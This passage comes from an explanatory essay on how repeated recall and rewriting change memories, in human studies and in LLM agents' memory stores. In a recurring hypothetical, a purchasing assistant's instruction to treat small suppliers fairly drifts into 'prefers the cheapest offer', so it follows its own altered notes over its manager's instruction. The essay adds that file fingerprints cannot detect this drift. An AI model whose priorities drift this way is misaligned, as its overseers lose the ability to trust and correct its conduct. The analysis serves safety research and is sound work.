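On the first day, students who had heard the story ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches than the control group, whether or not they believed it. Geraerts and colleagues suggest that just thinking about being ill put them off. After four months, the believers still ate fewer than both the control group and the students who had rejected the story. The groups ate about the same amount of the other fillings.

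The researchers couldn't assign people at random to believe the story. Students who were already less keen on egg salad may have found it easier to accept, and would have eaten less of it anyway. Another reason not to rely on this study alone is that the journal *Memory* retracted a different 2008 paper by Geraerts after her co-authors found errors and an undisclosed selection of participants (Retraction Watch, 2013). A university inquiry requested by the co-authors found errors but concluded that they weren't intentional. Other teams have reported effects similar to those in the egg-salad study. In *The persistence of false beliefs*, false beliefs about food also affected what people chose to eat. After two weeks, the beliefs and their consequences had weakened but not disappeared.

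Even if the result is sound, it may have little to do with values. Someone who thinks egg salad once made her ill has a new reason to avoid it, but she cares about her health as much as before. The same could happen with a moral value. If the shop owner came to believe, wrongly, that the dairy had once cheated her, she might stop buying from it because she cares about fairness. The false memory would have changed her conduct by changing her beliefs about the dairy, while her priorities stayed the same.

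Altered opinions are a better test in this respect, because the false information is about the person's own view rather than about eggs or dairies.

### Remembering one's good deeds

True memories, like false ones, can affect what someone does next. People who remember doing something good might do more of it because they see themselves as the kind of person who does it. Or they might do less because they feel they have done their share.

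In *When Does Feeling Moral Actually Make You a Better Person?* (2012), Paul Conway (not the Martin Conway whose model of memory appeared earlier) and Johanna Peetz tried to explain when each of these happens. They found that people who recalled their good or bad deeds in abstract terms tended to act consistently with them, while people who recalled them in concrete detail tended to compensate, becoming less generous after recalling a good deed and more generous after recalling a bad one. One of their three studies measured generosity by people's willingness to give real money to charity.

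For the shop owner, this would mean that thinking "I am loyal to my suppliers" keeps her loyal, while picturing the driver in the snow and what she did for him in return might make her feel that she owes nothing more. Pillemer's account of memories as directives would imply nearly the opposite.

The compensation half of this finding is an example of "moral licensing", an effect with a poor replication record. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) tried three times to reproduce one of its best-known results, in which people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities, and failed each time. Kuper and Bott (2019) re-examined the published studies and estimated that the licensing effect is small or absent after adjusting for publication bias. Neither paper tested Conway and Peetz's distinction between abstract and concrete recall, but it would be unwise to rely heavily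 on that distinction until a large study has replicated it.

Compensating wouldn't be a change of values anyway. A person who gives less today because she gave a lot yesterday still thinks giving matters, since otherwise she wouldn't take yesterday's giving into account.

### What a decisive study would measure

The general principles that Hall and colleagues reversed were close to values, but nobody checked later whether any change had lasted. In Strandberg's experiments, the shifts that lasted a week were in attitudes to school policy and the environment. The change that lasted four months was a dislike of egg salad. To conclude from these results that an altered memory can change a deep value, we would have to assume that values change in the same way as attitudes, and that effects seen over weeks or months would last for years. There is some reason to doubt both assumptions. In the Australian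 panel, people's most important values were also their most stable, and participants in the choice-blindness studies were better at noticing alterations to the opinions they held most firmly. Strandberg and colleagues propose testing personal values next, over longer periods.

Such a study could first measure people's priorities several times, using Schwartz's questionnaire and choices that require giving something up, such as dividing money with a stranger or spending an afternoon helping someone. The researchers would then show a random half of them a false record of their own earlier answers, such as one that ranked benevolence well below where they had put it. Another group would see the same ranking but be told it was somebody else's. If that group's priorities shifted just as much, the cause would be exposure to the ranking rather than a false memory of oneself.

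Researchers would then have to repeat the choices over a year or more, in situations unrelated to the original questions. If only the questionnaire answers changed, the false record would have changed people's story about themselves. If only one kind of choice changed, the record may have changed a particular attitude or a factual belief. A change in values should show up in many kinds of choice, and according to Schwartz's theory it should also make the opposing values, power and achievement, more important. Kiley and Vaisey's method could then test whether people were gradually returning to where they started.

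The analysis would have to include everyone who saw a false record, even those who spotted it, to avoid the selection problem in the egg-salad study. The sample would need to be large because roughly half the participants would probably correct the record, and if values behaved like the political attitudes in Strandberg's experiments, a shift of only about 5 to 7 points out of 100 would remain after the first week.

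The hardest problem with this study is ethical, because it would have to leave people with a false belief about their own values for a year, while they made real decisions about work, money and other people. Hall and colleagues left people with a false belief about their own opinions for a few minutes, and Strandberg and colleagues did so for a week.

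## What does repeated recalling and rewriting lead to?

In the choice-blindness experiments, researchers altered a person's answer once. A life story or an agent's memory file can change many times, and each change starts from the result of the last one. These small changes might cancel out, or they might add up, possibly in a predictable direction.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described an early test of repeated recall in *Remembering* (1932). He showed someone a story or picture, took it away, and asked them to reproduce it from memory. The next person memorised that reproduction, and so on down a chain. When English speakers passed on "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, they dropped many of its supernatural details or replaced them with things familiar in English culture. In another chain, an Egyptian hieroglyph that looked like an owl became a drawing of a cat.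 Bartlett concluded that people reconstruct memories partly from what their culture leads them to expect, and that a chain exaggerates this.

### Why a chain forgets its start

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out mathematically where such chains end. It models how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. Each learner receives some data $d$, such as a few sentences, infers a hypothesis $h$ about which language produced them, and uses $h$ to produce new data for the next learner. All learners have the same prior $p(h)$, which is how likely they think each hypothesis is before seeing any data. They combine this prior with the data by Bayes' rule, then pick a hypothesis at random according to the resulting probabilities $p(h \mid d)$.

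After enough generations, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner saw. To see why, suppose that one generation's hypotheses already follow the prior. The next generation then picks hypothesis $h'$ with probability

$$\sum_d p(h' \mid d) \sum_h p(d \mid h)\,p(h) = \sum_d p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) = p(h')$$

so the prior reproduces itself. As long as the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't go round in a fixed cycle, it will approach this distribution from any starting point. It doesn't have to stop changing. If the prior gives a hypothesis a 70% chance, that hypothesis will turn up in about 70% of late generations.

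Their simplest example has only two languages, and it applies equally to two notes in the purchasing assistant's memory store. Suppose each rewrite has a 2% chance of turning "treat small suppliers fairly" into "prefers the cheapest offer", and a 1% chance of doing the reverse. In the long run, the note will favour fairness with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02), or one third. If a thousand assistants began with the fairness note, about 82% would have it after ten rewrites and about 37% after a hundred. Making both errors ten times rarer would slow the process about tenfold, but the share would still fall to one third.

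If "prefers the cheapest offer" never changed back, it would be what Griffiths and Kalish call a sink, a state that the chain can enter but not leave. Every assistant would eventually reach it. A chain with several sinks gets stuck in one of them, and which one depends partly on where the chain started, so the convergence result no longer holds. The result also changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking at random. The outcome then depends on both the prior and the amount of information that passes from one learner to the next.

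### Ten rewrites in numbers

Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, applied the same reasoning to memory. In their model, someone who has had a brief or unclear look at something remembers a compromise between what they saw and what they expected. For a quantity such as a length, this gives

$$x_{n+1} = w\,x_n + (1-w)\,p + \varepsilon_{n+1}$$

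Here $x_n$ is the current version, $p$ is the mean of the prior, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The weight $w$ is $1/(1+\sigma_x^2/\sigma_0^2)$, where $\sigma_x$ measures the noise in what the person saw and $\sigma_0$ measures how much they expect such things to vary. The noisier the observation, the more people rely on the prior, and the faster the influence of the starting version fades.

In a single act of remembering, this compromise makes memories more accurate on average if the prior is accurate. Someone who vaguely remembers an enormous fish is probably right to guess that it was a little smaller, because most fish are. The compromise becomes a problem when the next person treats the adjusted size as a new observation and adjusts it again.

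Suppose we score notes on a scale where 10 is an instruction to make large allowances for small suppliers and 0 is the kind of note the model would predict for a purchasing assistant. With $w = 0.8$, the average version scores 8 after one rewrite, 6.4 after two, and about 1.07 (10 × 0.8¹⁰) after ten. If the system rereads the raw record each time instead of its last summary, the average stays at 8, because each new version includes the adjustment only once. Rereading the raw record at every fifth rewrite would also help, as the average would fall from 8 to about 3.3 and then return to 8.

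So far the prior has stayed fixed, but people's expectations can change with what they remember. An invented extension, which is an illustration and not a published model, shows what difference this could make. Before each rewrite, let the prior move from its original value $p$ a fraction $k$ of the way towards the current memory. The prior is then $(1-k)p + kx_n$, and substituting this into the first equation gives

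$$x_{n+1} = [\,w + (1-w)k\,]\,x_n + (1-w)(1-k)\,p + \varepsilon_{n+1}$$

The term in square brackets is the persistence, which is how much of the current version's distance from the original prior remains after each rewrite. The table uses $w = 0.8$, an original prior of 0, a first memory of 10, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| What the system does | Persistence | Average after 10 rewrites | Average after 20 rewrites | Spread around the average after 10 rewrites |
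| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrites the last version, fixed prior ($k = 0$) | 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.12 | 1.7 |
| Rewrites the last version, prior moves halfway ($k = 0.5$) | 0.9 | 3.49 | 1.22 | 2.2 |
| Rewrites the last version, prior moves all the way ($k = 1$) | 1 | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Rereads the raw record each time, fixed prior | none | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |

In the third row, the average over many assistants stays at 10, but each assistant's own note wanders. Nothing pulls it back, so the noise accumulates. After a hundred rewrites the spread would be 10, as large as the original distance between the memory and the prior. This process follows the same equation as Kiley and Vaisey's active updating model.

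The figures for $k = 0.5$ depend on the prior always starting from its original value. If the prior kept each shift instead, it and the memory would meet at about 8.3 on average. The assistant would then expect exactly what its notes contained, and it would have no internal sign that the memory or the prior had moved.

### Fish that get narrower

Xu and Griffiths tested their model with drawings of fish that differed only in width. They first trained two groups of students to recognise fish from an imaginary fish farm. The farm's fish averaged 3.66 cm wide for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. The students then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted a second fish to match it. Each student's adjusted fish became the ones the next student saw. Each group had 18 students, and both groups started with the same range of widths.

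The first students' answers averaged 4.22 cm in one group and 4.21 cm in the other. By the eighteenth student, the averages were 3.20 and 3.68 cm. The group trained on wider fish ended with the higher average, as the model predicts, but both averages were well below the widths the students had learned.

The second experiment is more relevant to autobiographical memory, because each student received their own earlier answers without knowing it. Each student had three chains of 40 trials, starting from a narrow, a medium and a wide fish. The chains took about 20 trials to converge, and after that they averaged 3.32 cm in one group and 4.01 cm in the other. So a person who repeatedly reproduces their own memory can behave much like a chain of strangers. But the researchers excluded students whose chains didn't converge, so the experiment can't show how often convergence happens. It also took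 place in one session, with a half-second look at each fish, which is very different from retelling a career over thirty years.

To find out why the fish ended up so narrow, Xu and Griffiths repeated the second experiment without any training. The chains settled at 3.54 cm, and the researchers concluded that students had combined their training with an existing expectation that fish are fairly narrow. This explanation fits the group trained on wide fish. But the other group's chains ended at 3.20 and 3.32 cm, and a compromise between 3.54 and 3.66 cm should not be narrower than both. Something else, or perhaps chance, must have made the fish narrower.

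Students may have drawn every fish slightly too narrow. If each version is too low by a constant amount $b$, the chain settles $b/(1-w)$ below the prior. In the first experiment $w$ was about 0.66, so drawing each fish 0.1 cm too narrow would lower the final average by about 0.3 cm. Similarly, if a summariser leaves out slightly too many qualifications each time it rewrites an agent's notes, the result could be far blunter than you would expect from any single rewrite.

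In the last experiment, students learned about red fish and blue fish of different average widths. When they could see the colour on every trial, the red and blue chains settled at different widths for 34 of the 35 students. A label that stays the same can therefore determine where a chain ends up, even while the rest of the memory changes. A self-description file that the system never rewrites might have a similar effect on an agent's notes.

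### Language models as their own audience

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran chains of this kind with GPT-4. In one task, they told the model a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a random age between 1 and the model's answer, told the model that a man was that old, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, and the model's weights stayed fixed.

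The chains settled after about two steps for lifespans, but took ten for poem lengths and eleven for film earnings. The results looked much like those from earlier experiments with people, although the researchers had to compare them by eye because they had only graphs of the human data. One exception was the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately.

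In another task, Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in the next hundred. They used its prediction to generate ten new flips, then repeated the process. Most chains of predictions ended near all heads or all tails, and they took this distribution to be the model's prior.

Cui and Yu (2025) offered a different explanation in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*. Suppose the model has no expectation about coins and predicts the proportion it has just seen. Ten random flips usually won't match that proportion, so the chain wanders until it produces ten heads or ten tails, and then stays there. The average over many chains doesn't change, so if they start with three heads out of ten, 30% will end at all heads and 70% at all tails. This resembles the case of $k = 1$ in the table, except that the wandering stops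 at either end of the scale.

A chain that is converging on a prior should end in the same place from any start, so Cui and Yu varied the starting number of heads. GPT-4o-mini's final answers depended on that number almost exactly as their explanation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same results from every start, and their answers didn't cluster at the two extremes. In the lifespan task, every model converged to similar answers from different starts. Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so its coin result could still reflect a real prior. But their results show that stable final answers don't by themselves prove that a prior produced them.

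### Fifty retellings

Notes about what an agent should care about are more like stories than coin flips. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through 50-step chains, using six models. They told the models either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long each version was.

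For each measure, they drew a straight line that predicted the final score from the first one:

$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

Texts keep their differences from one another when $s$ is close to 1, and end up alike wherever they began when $s$ is close to 0. Perez and colleagues call $1-s$ the strength of the attractor and $I/(1-s)$ its position, the score that texts move towards. In the purchasing example with a fixed prior, ten rewrites give an $s$ of about 0.11, so the strength is 0.89 and the position is the prior, 0. They avoid the word "prior" because they don't want to assume that language models have priors in the way people do.

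Asking models to rephrase a text produced the weakest attractors, and asking them to continue it produced the strongest. An instruction to "keep this note accurate" should therefore preserve more than an instruction to "update it as you learn who you are", though the experiment included neither instruction. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten the texts, while Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

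The first rewrite could also be misleading. In one comparison, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B after one step, but by the ninth step, Llama's text was much less toxic. A developer who checks a single rewrite before turning on automatic rewriting could therefore choose the wrong model.

Later experiments found more varied outcomes. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When a model always chose the most likely next word, it usually started repeating itself. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When a model chose words with some randomness, it kept producing new sentences for much longer. Switching between two models added variety, but some sentences still came back. The researchers counted exact wordings, which can keep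 changing after the meaning has settled. Still, they warn that repeated rephrasing is not guaranteed to reach a single end state.

Factual accuracy can also keep falling. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had language models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item began with a court fining a lorry driver whose load had fallen off and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, the fine had gone to a bus. After fifty, the bus was receiving compensation, and after a hundred, a small car was. For news articles, the same model lost factual accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Stricter instructions reduced the loss, as did a lower temperature, which makes the model's word choices less random.

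The news item lost the detail of who had done wrong, which is the kind of detail that matters most when someone draws a moral from an event. If an agent's log attributed a late delivery to a supplier and a summary attributed it to the agent, the agent could record the opposite of the right lesson. Agents don't normally translate their notes into Thai and back, so the speed of the damage here is weak evidence of how quickly their notes would degrade. The tests also relied mostly on small or older models, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

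### When the rewriter, the facts or the checks change

The prediction that a chain will settle on the prior assumes that the same rewriter produces every version, nothing new happens, and nobody corrects the result. All three assumptions often fail for people and agents.

A person's prior develops with experience and is partly their own. If all adults had the same prior and their values behaved like one of these chains, the correlation between people's early and late answers would keep falling towards zero. In the Dutch panel, it fell only a little between the third year and the twelfth. So if adults' values do return to something, it probably differs from person to person.

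For an agent, the rewriter changes when a developer replaces the underlying model. Since Perez and colleagues found different attractors in different models, a note that had stopped changing under one model might start changing again under the next. The rewriter also changes if a developer trains new models on the old ones' output. This can cause a loss of variety, usually called *model collapse*. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), five chains of models trained this way became more alike over ten generations, which suggests that they were approaching a shared prior. Filtering the output for quality slowed the convergence, so partial correction may delay it without preventing it.

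The theory in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) points to a different risk, that rare patterns can disappear by chance when each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's text. Without sampling error, many different distributions of text could reproduce themselves exactly, so the chain need not return to any particular one. This theory is the closest published parallel to the moving prior in the invented extension, though it concerns model weights rather than notes.

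New experience can move a note away from the prior, but only if that experience is independent of the note. The purchasing assistant's own orders wouldn't be independent, since the note influences them, but a complaint from its manager would be.

Fixed text is a weaker kind of correction, because it affects every rewrite without checking whether the result is true. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this with a model that repeatedly replaces words in a sentence. When the opening "Albert Einstein said that" stayed fixed, one run produced a remark about general relativity. With Elvis Presley's name instead, another produced a remark mentioning a press conference. Neither remark was a real quotation, but each fitted its speaker. A fixed self-description file might likewise keep an agent's notes in character while their account of events becomes less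 accurate.

### What if the prior is good?

Convergence to the prior might seem reassuring if training has given the model good values, since repeated rewriting would keep returning its notes to them. The best example is toxicity, which quickly fell to nearly zero in Perez and colleagues' chains. Models further trained to follow instructions seemed to have a stronger attractor at that low level than base models did. Developers generally train models to avoid toxic language, so the chains moved in the direction they wanted.

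But a chain of rewrites that removes insults also removes the record that they happened. If a supplier sent the purchasing assistant an abusive message, several rewrites might turn it into a "difficult conversation". The agent's notes would stay polite, but its manager would no longer know why to stop dealing with that supplier.

The prior that governs rewriting is also an expectation about what such a note usually contains, which can differ from how the model acts. A model might treat small suppliers fairly when it has no notes, yet its prior for a purchasing policy might be mostly about price. Repeated rewriting would then gradually turn a note about fairness into one about price, and the model might follow that note instead of treating suppliers fairly as it would have without it. Convergence to the prior therefore preserves trained values only if the prior for the notes contains them.

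Researchers could check this by starting one chain from a note to favour small suppliers and another from a note to ignore them. If both chains ended with similar notes, the researchers could compare what an assistant buys when it reads those notes with what it buys when its memory store is empty. Any difference would mean that the notes had converged on something other than the values the model shows without them.

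## What happens to an AI agent's memory when it keeps rewriting it?

In the telephone-game experiments, a language model rephrased a text up to fifty times, each time working only from the previous version. An agent's memory system can instead keep the original logs, take in new experience between rewrites, or leave the stored text alone and change only how the agent reads it. So we need to know what the system saves each time before asking what repeated use does to an agent's memory.

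### Four designs

Suppose the purchasing assistant retrieves its log entry about the rushed order from the large distributor. In an append-only system, it can add an entry about today's order, but the old entry stays as it was.

The assistant can also reinterpret the old entry for the present situation without saving the interpretation. It might decide that the rushed order is irrelevant because today's order has no deadline, act on that decision and then discard it. *MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works like this. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (Ji, Li and Hooi, 2026) presents MRAgent, which also leaves its stored memories unchanged, but whose "reconstruction" is a step-by-step search through them.

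A system can also change the links between memories, so that the memory of the rushed order is easier or harder to retrieve next time. REALM, described in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does this after every question it answers. Song and colleagues call this reconsolidation, although it doesn't change the text of the memories.

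Lastly, the system can rewrite the content, as Anthropic's "dreaming" process and many research systems do. According to Song and colleagues, Mem0 adds, updates or deletes entries whenever it receives a new fact, and A-Mem revises the descriptions and keywords of neighbouring notes whenever it adds a new note.

| Design | The old entry | What else changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Append only | Stays word for word | The system adds new entries |
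| Reinterpret at retrieval | Stays word for word | The model works out what the entry means for the current task, then discards the result |
| Change links | Stays word for word | Some memories become easier to find together |
| Rewrite content | The model replaces it | Later rewrites may start from the new version |

A product can combine these designs. OpenClaw, for example, keeps daily logs and also edits its long-term memory file every night. Only the design in the last row resembles the popular claim that people rewrite a memory whenever they recall it. The resemblance is loose because these systems mostly rewrite a note when new information arrives or on a schedule, not because the agent has just read it.

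### Nineteen puzzles

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the rewriting design in detail in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. Their clearest experiment used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. GPT-5.4 had already solved all 19 without memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it write strategy notes for later use.

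In the one-pass version, GPT-5.4 read all the solutions together and wrote its notes in a single update. In the streamed version, it updated its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only ten of the 19 puzzles (52.6%) with the streamed notes, but still solved all or nearly all of them with the one-pass notes. Both versions used the same correct solutions, so bad information can't explain the difference. (The paper's abstract says that GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the puzzles, but the results show it solved roughly that share.)

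The fall from 100% is probably exaggerated, though. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison ten times, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% with one-pass notes and 55.8% with streamed notes.

One reason may be that GPT-5.4 never solved these puzzles reliably. The researchers also listed the 33 puzzles that it solved without memory in at least half of ten runs, and it averaged 58.5% on them. If it could always solve the original 19, they would all be on this list, and the average would be about 79% or higher. So it probably solved some of the 19 partly by luck the first time.

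The results for the longer list are therefore more informative:

| Memory | Average solved per run | Solved at least once in ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Notes after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Notes after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one round, the average had hardly changed, but GPT-5.4 now failed 11 puzzles in all ten runs. It solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. Without memory, it can't have averaged more than about 63% on those 22, because it had solved each of the 11 it later failed at least half the time. The notes had made it much better at some puzzles and unable to solve others, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the average. By the tenth round, its success rate on the puzzles it could still solve had also fallen, to about 64%.

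### Do better models avoid this?

Zhang and colleagues also gave four models more control over their notes. The models ran in a coding agent called OpenCode and could inspect, revise and delete their notes as they worked through a long stream of puzzles. The scores are the percentage of 50 test puzzles solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score | Updates before best score | Score after 400 updates |
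| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

All four models ended below their best score, and two ended below their score without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them. Some decline is expected, because the best of several scores usually includes some luck. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle above its score without memory. But GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each dropped by 11 puzzles out of 50, which is much harder to explain by chance.

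The same caution applies to a broader test of seven published memory systems, each of which fell from its best score in at least one setting. Zhang and colleagues did rule out overly long prompts as an explanation. Padding the prompt with thousands of other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens (words or parts of words), lowered the score by less than four percentage points.

### Which part of an update does the damage?

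The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order but restricted what it could do to its notes. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles of the same types. Without any memory, it solved 38.6% of these.

| What the model could do | Solved after 400 updates |
| --- | --- |
| Rewrite its notes freely | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
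| Only add notes, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no notes | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that editing notes in place is the most damaging single step, but their results don't clearly support this. Forbidding edits but leaving the earlier notes visible raised the score by 6.8 points, about as much as the score varied between runs with free rewriting. Hiding the earlier notes as well raised it by another 20 points.

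So the bigger problem may be that the old notes influence each new one the model writes. An agent could then preserve every note word for word and still drift, because earlier mistakes would shape each addition. The chains in the previous section drifted towards a prior in this way, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether notes with different starting points ended up alike.

Hiding the old notes is impractical because the model can't tell what it has already written down. When the model updated its notes after every eight puzzles, the version with hidden notes accumulated nearly five times as many entries as the version with visible notes and eventually overflowed the context window. It also no longer scored better. With fewer updates, mistakes had fewer chances to build on each other, and seeing the old notes may have helped the model work out where new material belonged.

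Larger batches also helped when the model could rewrite freely. It solved 59.0% of the test puzzles when it updated its notes after every 32 puzzles, and 43.2% when it updated them after each one. Products that rewrite memory on a schedule may benefit in the same way. Anthropic's process reads many transcripts together, although it also reads the existing store. OpenClaw's process doesn't let the model write replacement prose, so it is closest to the version that could add and delete but not edit. Zhang and colleagues tested neither product, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

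The faulty notes often contained the same mistake as the purchasing assistant's "prefers the cheapest offer". In a simulated science lab, an agent had to test whether objects conducted electricity and sort them into boxes. Its notes came to include the advice that "the green box can be the correct destination for a conductive result", which looks like a detail from one task rather than a lesson about conductivity. Other notes lost the conditions under which they applied. In a simulated online shop, deleting one note raised the agent's success rate, because that note had led it to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something.

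### Keeping the originals

The raw solutions did best in the last table, and their usefulness didn't decline as more of them accumulated. The same was true on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. GPT-5.4-mini completed about 52% of them without memory and 91% with raw logs of earlier tasks in its prompt. With summaries from three published methods, it completed 57% to 75%.

Agents sometimes did better with summaries than with raw logs. On AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of the tasks with one method's summaries and at most 70% with raw logs. But the general pattern suggests that developers should test any summarising method against the logs it summarises, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. When the researchers let agents decide what to do with each experience, the agents mostly kept it raw and wrote few summaries.

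An agent can't keep everything in its prompt forever, and Zhang and colleagues accept that long-running agents will eventually need summaries. But a system that also keeps the logs can check a doubtful summary against them.

### Reinterpreting without saving

Even an accurate memory can mislead an agent if the situation has changed. Zhang and colleagues partly repaired the damage from bad notes by optimising the prompt, which raised the score from 47.9% to 66.3%. The optimised prompt told the model to treat its notes as tentative hints and to ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

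MemHarness has the agent check whether a memory applies before using it. Each stored memory contains a short principle and a description of the situation it came from. When the agent retrieves one, it compares that situation with the current one and writes guidance for its next action. If nothing in the memory applies, the agent rejects it and relies on its own reasoning. Wu and colleagues trained a small model to do this by rewarding it when it completed the task.

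The trained agent completed 85.2% of the household tasks when it could reinterpret its memories. When it had to use them unchanged, it completed 79.6%, which was worse than the 83.0% it completed with no memory. The differences were smaller in the simulated shop, where it scored 75.6% with reinterpretation, 74.6% with unchanged memories and 73.6% with no memory. Reinterpretation helped, but memory added only about two points to what the trained agent could do without it. An agent trained without reinterpretation scored 76.4% on the household tasks, so most of the trained agent's improvement over it remained when Wu and colleagues switched the memory off.

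Without the descriptions of the old situations, the agent's success rate on household tasks fell from 85.2% to 80.0%. An agent can set aside a principle such as "take the cheapest offer" much more easily when the description shows that the principle came from an emergency.

Because the agent starts from the same stored text each time, one bad interpretation doesn't become the basis of the next. Rereading the raw record had the same advantage in the previous section's example. But MemHarness can still drift. Its principles are already summaries of earlier experience, and during training it also wrote new ones from what the agent had done. The agent had acted on its own interpretations, so an interpretation could affect the stored principles even if it was never saved.

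MRAgent has less to reinterpret because its main task is to find the right memories. In one example, MRAgent has to work out what Caroline was doing when her friend Nate won a video game tournament. A search for the tournament finds nothing about Caroline. MRAgent first finds that Nate won in July, then looks for what Caroline did that month. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 84.2% on a test of questions about long conversations, compared with 68.3% for the best competing system. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that MRAgent can't update or condense old memories, so its store only grows.

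### Changing the links

The best case for reorganising memory after use comes from REALM. It stores memories as a network in which each point holds a person or object, an event, a longer episode or a fact. Every link has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. After the agent answers a question, a language model reviews the memories that the agent retrieved and decides which links to add, strengthen or weaken. It also gives its confidence $c$ in each decision. When it strengthens a link, the new weight is

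$$w' = w + c(1-w)$$

If a link has a weight of 0.5 and the model's confidence is 0.6, the weight rises to 0.8. The closer the weight is to 1, the less each further step can add.

On LoCoMo, the same test of long conversations, REALM answered 76.0% of the questions correctly with the older model GPT-4o-mini, compared with 68.8% for the best competing system. Without the relinking step, REALM scored 74.0%, so relinking accounts for about two points of its seven-point lead. Relinking helped most, by about five points, with questions that required several memories or outside knowledge. Changing the order of the questions made little difference.

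On a second test, LongMemEval, relinking raised REALM's score from 63.0% to 65.1%, moving it ahead of a competitor at 63.8%. But LongMemEval has only one question for each set of conversations, so REALM had no earlier questions to learn from. Song and colleagues therefore generated up to six practice questions from the conversation that contained the answer. In ordinary use, earlier questions would often be about something else, so relinking might help less.

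Reconsolidation in Nader's sense acts on the stored memory itself. REALM changes how easily the agent finds a memory, which is closer to the view that anisomycin makes memories inaccessible without erasing them. REALM can also alter a memory's text, but it does this at a different time, when new information arrives and the model merges it into an existing entry. The instructions for that step include the warning that "an incorrect merge may cause irreversible information loss".

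Changing the links between memories can change how an agent behaves, even if the text of each memory stays the same. Suppose the purchasing assistant often consults its record of the rushed order, and the system strengthens the links to that record each time. Eventually, the assistant might retrieve the record whenever it buys anything and seldom retrieve the manager's instruction to treat small suppliers fairly. This resembles the loop between goals and memories in Conway's model.

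### Better scores and different priorities

These experiments measured whether agents solved puzzles, completed tasks or remembered facts, but not what they valued. These scores could rise or fall when an agent's priorities change. For example, a purchasing assistant that stopped waiting for small suppliers might well complete more orders on time.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested something a little closer to conduct in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* They gave an agent 50 requests that each lacked a necessary detail, so that it had to ask the user before acting, and then 50 complete requests, for which unnecessary questions counted against it. They compared several ways for the agent to learn from experience while its weights stayed fixed.

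With GEPA, a method that rewrites a shared section of the agent's instructions, the agent improved by 15.5 points on incomplete requests during the first half. By the end of the second half, it had partly unlearned when to ask, and only 2.5 points of that gain remained. With ReasoningBank, which stores separate lessons and retrieves the most similar one for each task, the gain also shrank, from 12.5 points to 4.5. The earlier lessons were still in the store, but the two kinds of request look alike, so the agent sometimes retrieved a lesson meant for the other kind. Adding lessons to an append-only memory can therefore change how an agent behaves.

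Asking before acting resembles a priority more than solving a puzzle does. But the agent may still have prioritized asking whenever something was missing and misjudged which requests were complete. Rewriting also had benefits. Across the four task sequences Chen and colleagues tested, GEPA ended with the largest average improvement, 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for ReasoningBank.

A developer might try to rule out unwanted change by separating the agent's identity from what it learns. The system could compute a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the file that defines the agent, and keep all new lessons in a different store. Altering the file would change the hash, but summarising experience would not, because the hash doesn't cover the lessons.

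Comparing the file's fingerprints would help an auditor who needs to know that nobody has tampered with the agent's official instructions. But identical fingerprints before and after a summary show only that the file hasn't changed, which the design guarantees anyway. If the file contained an instruction to treat small suppliers fairly and the separate store contained a note that the company prefers the cheapest offer, the fingerprint would be the same whichever one the purchasing assistant followed.

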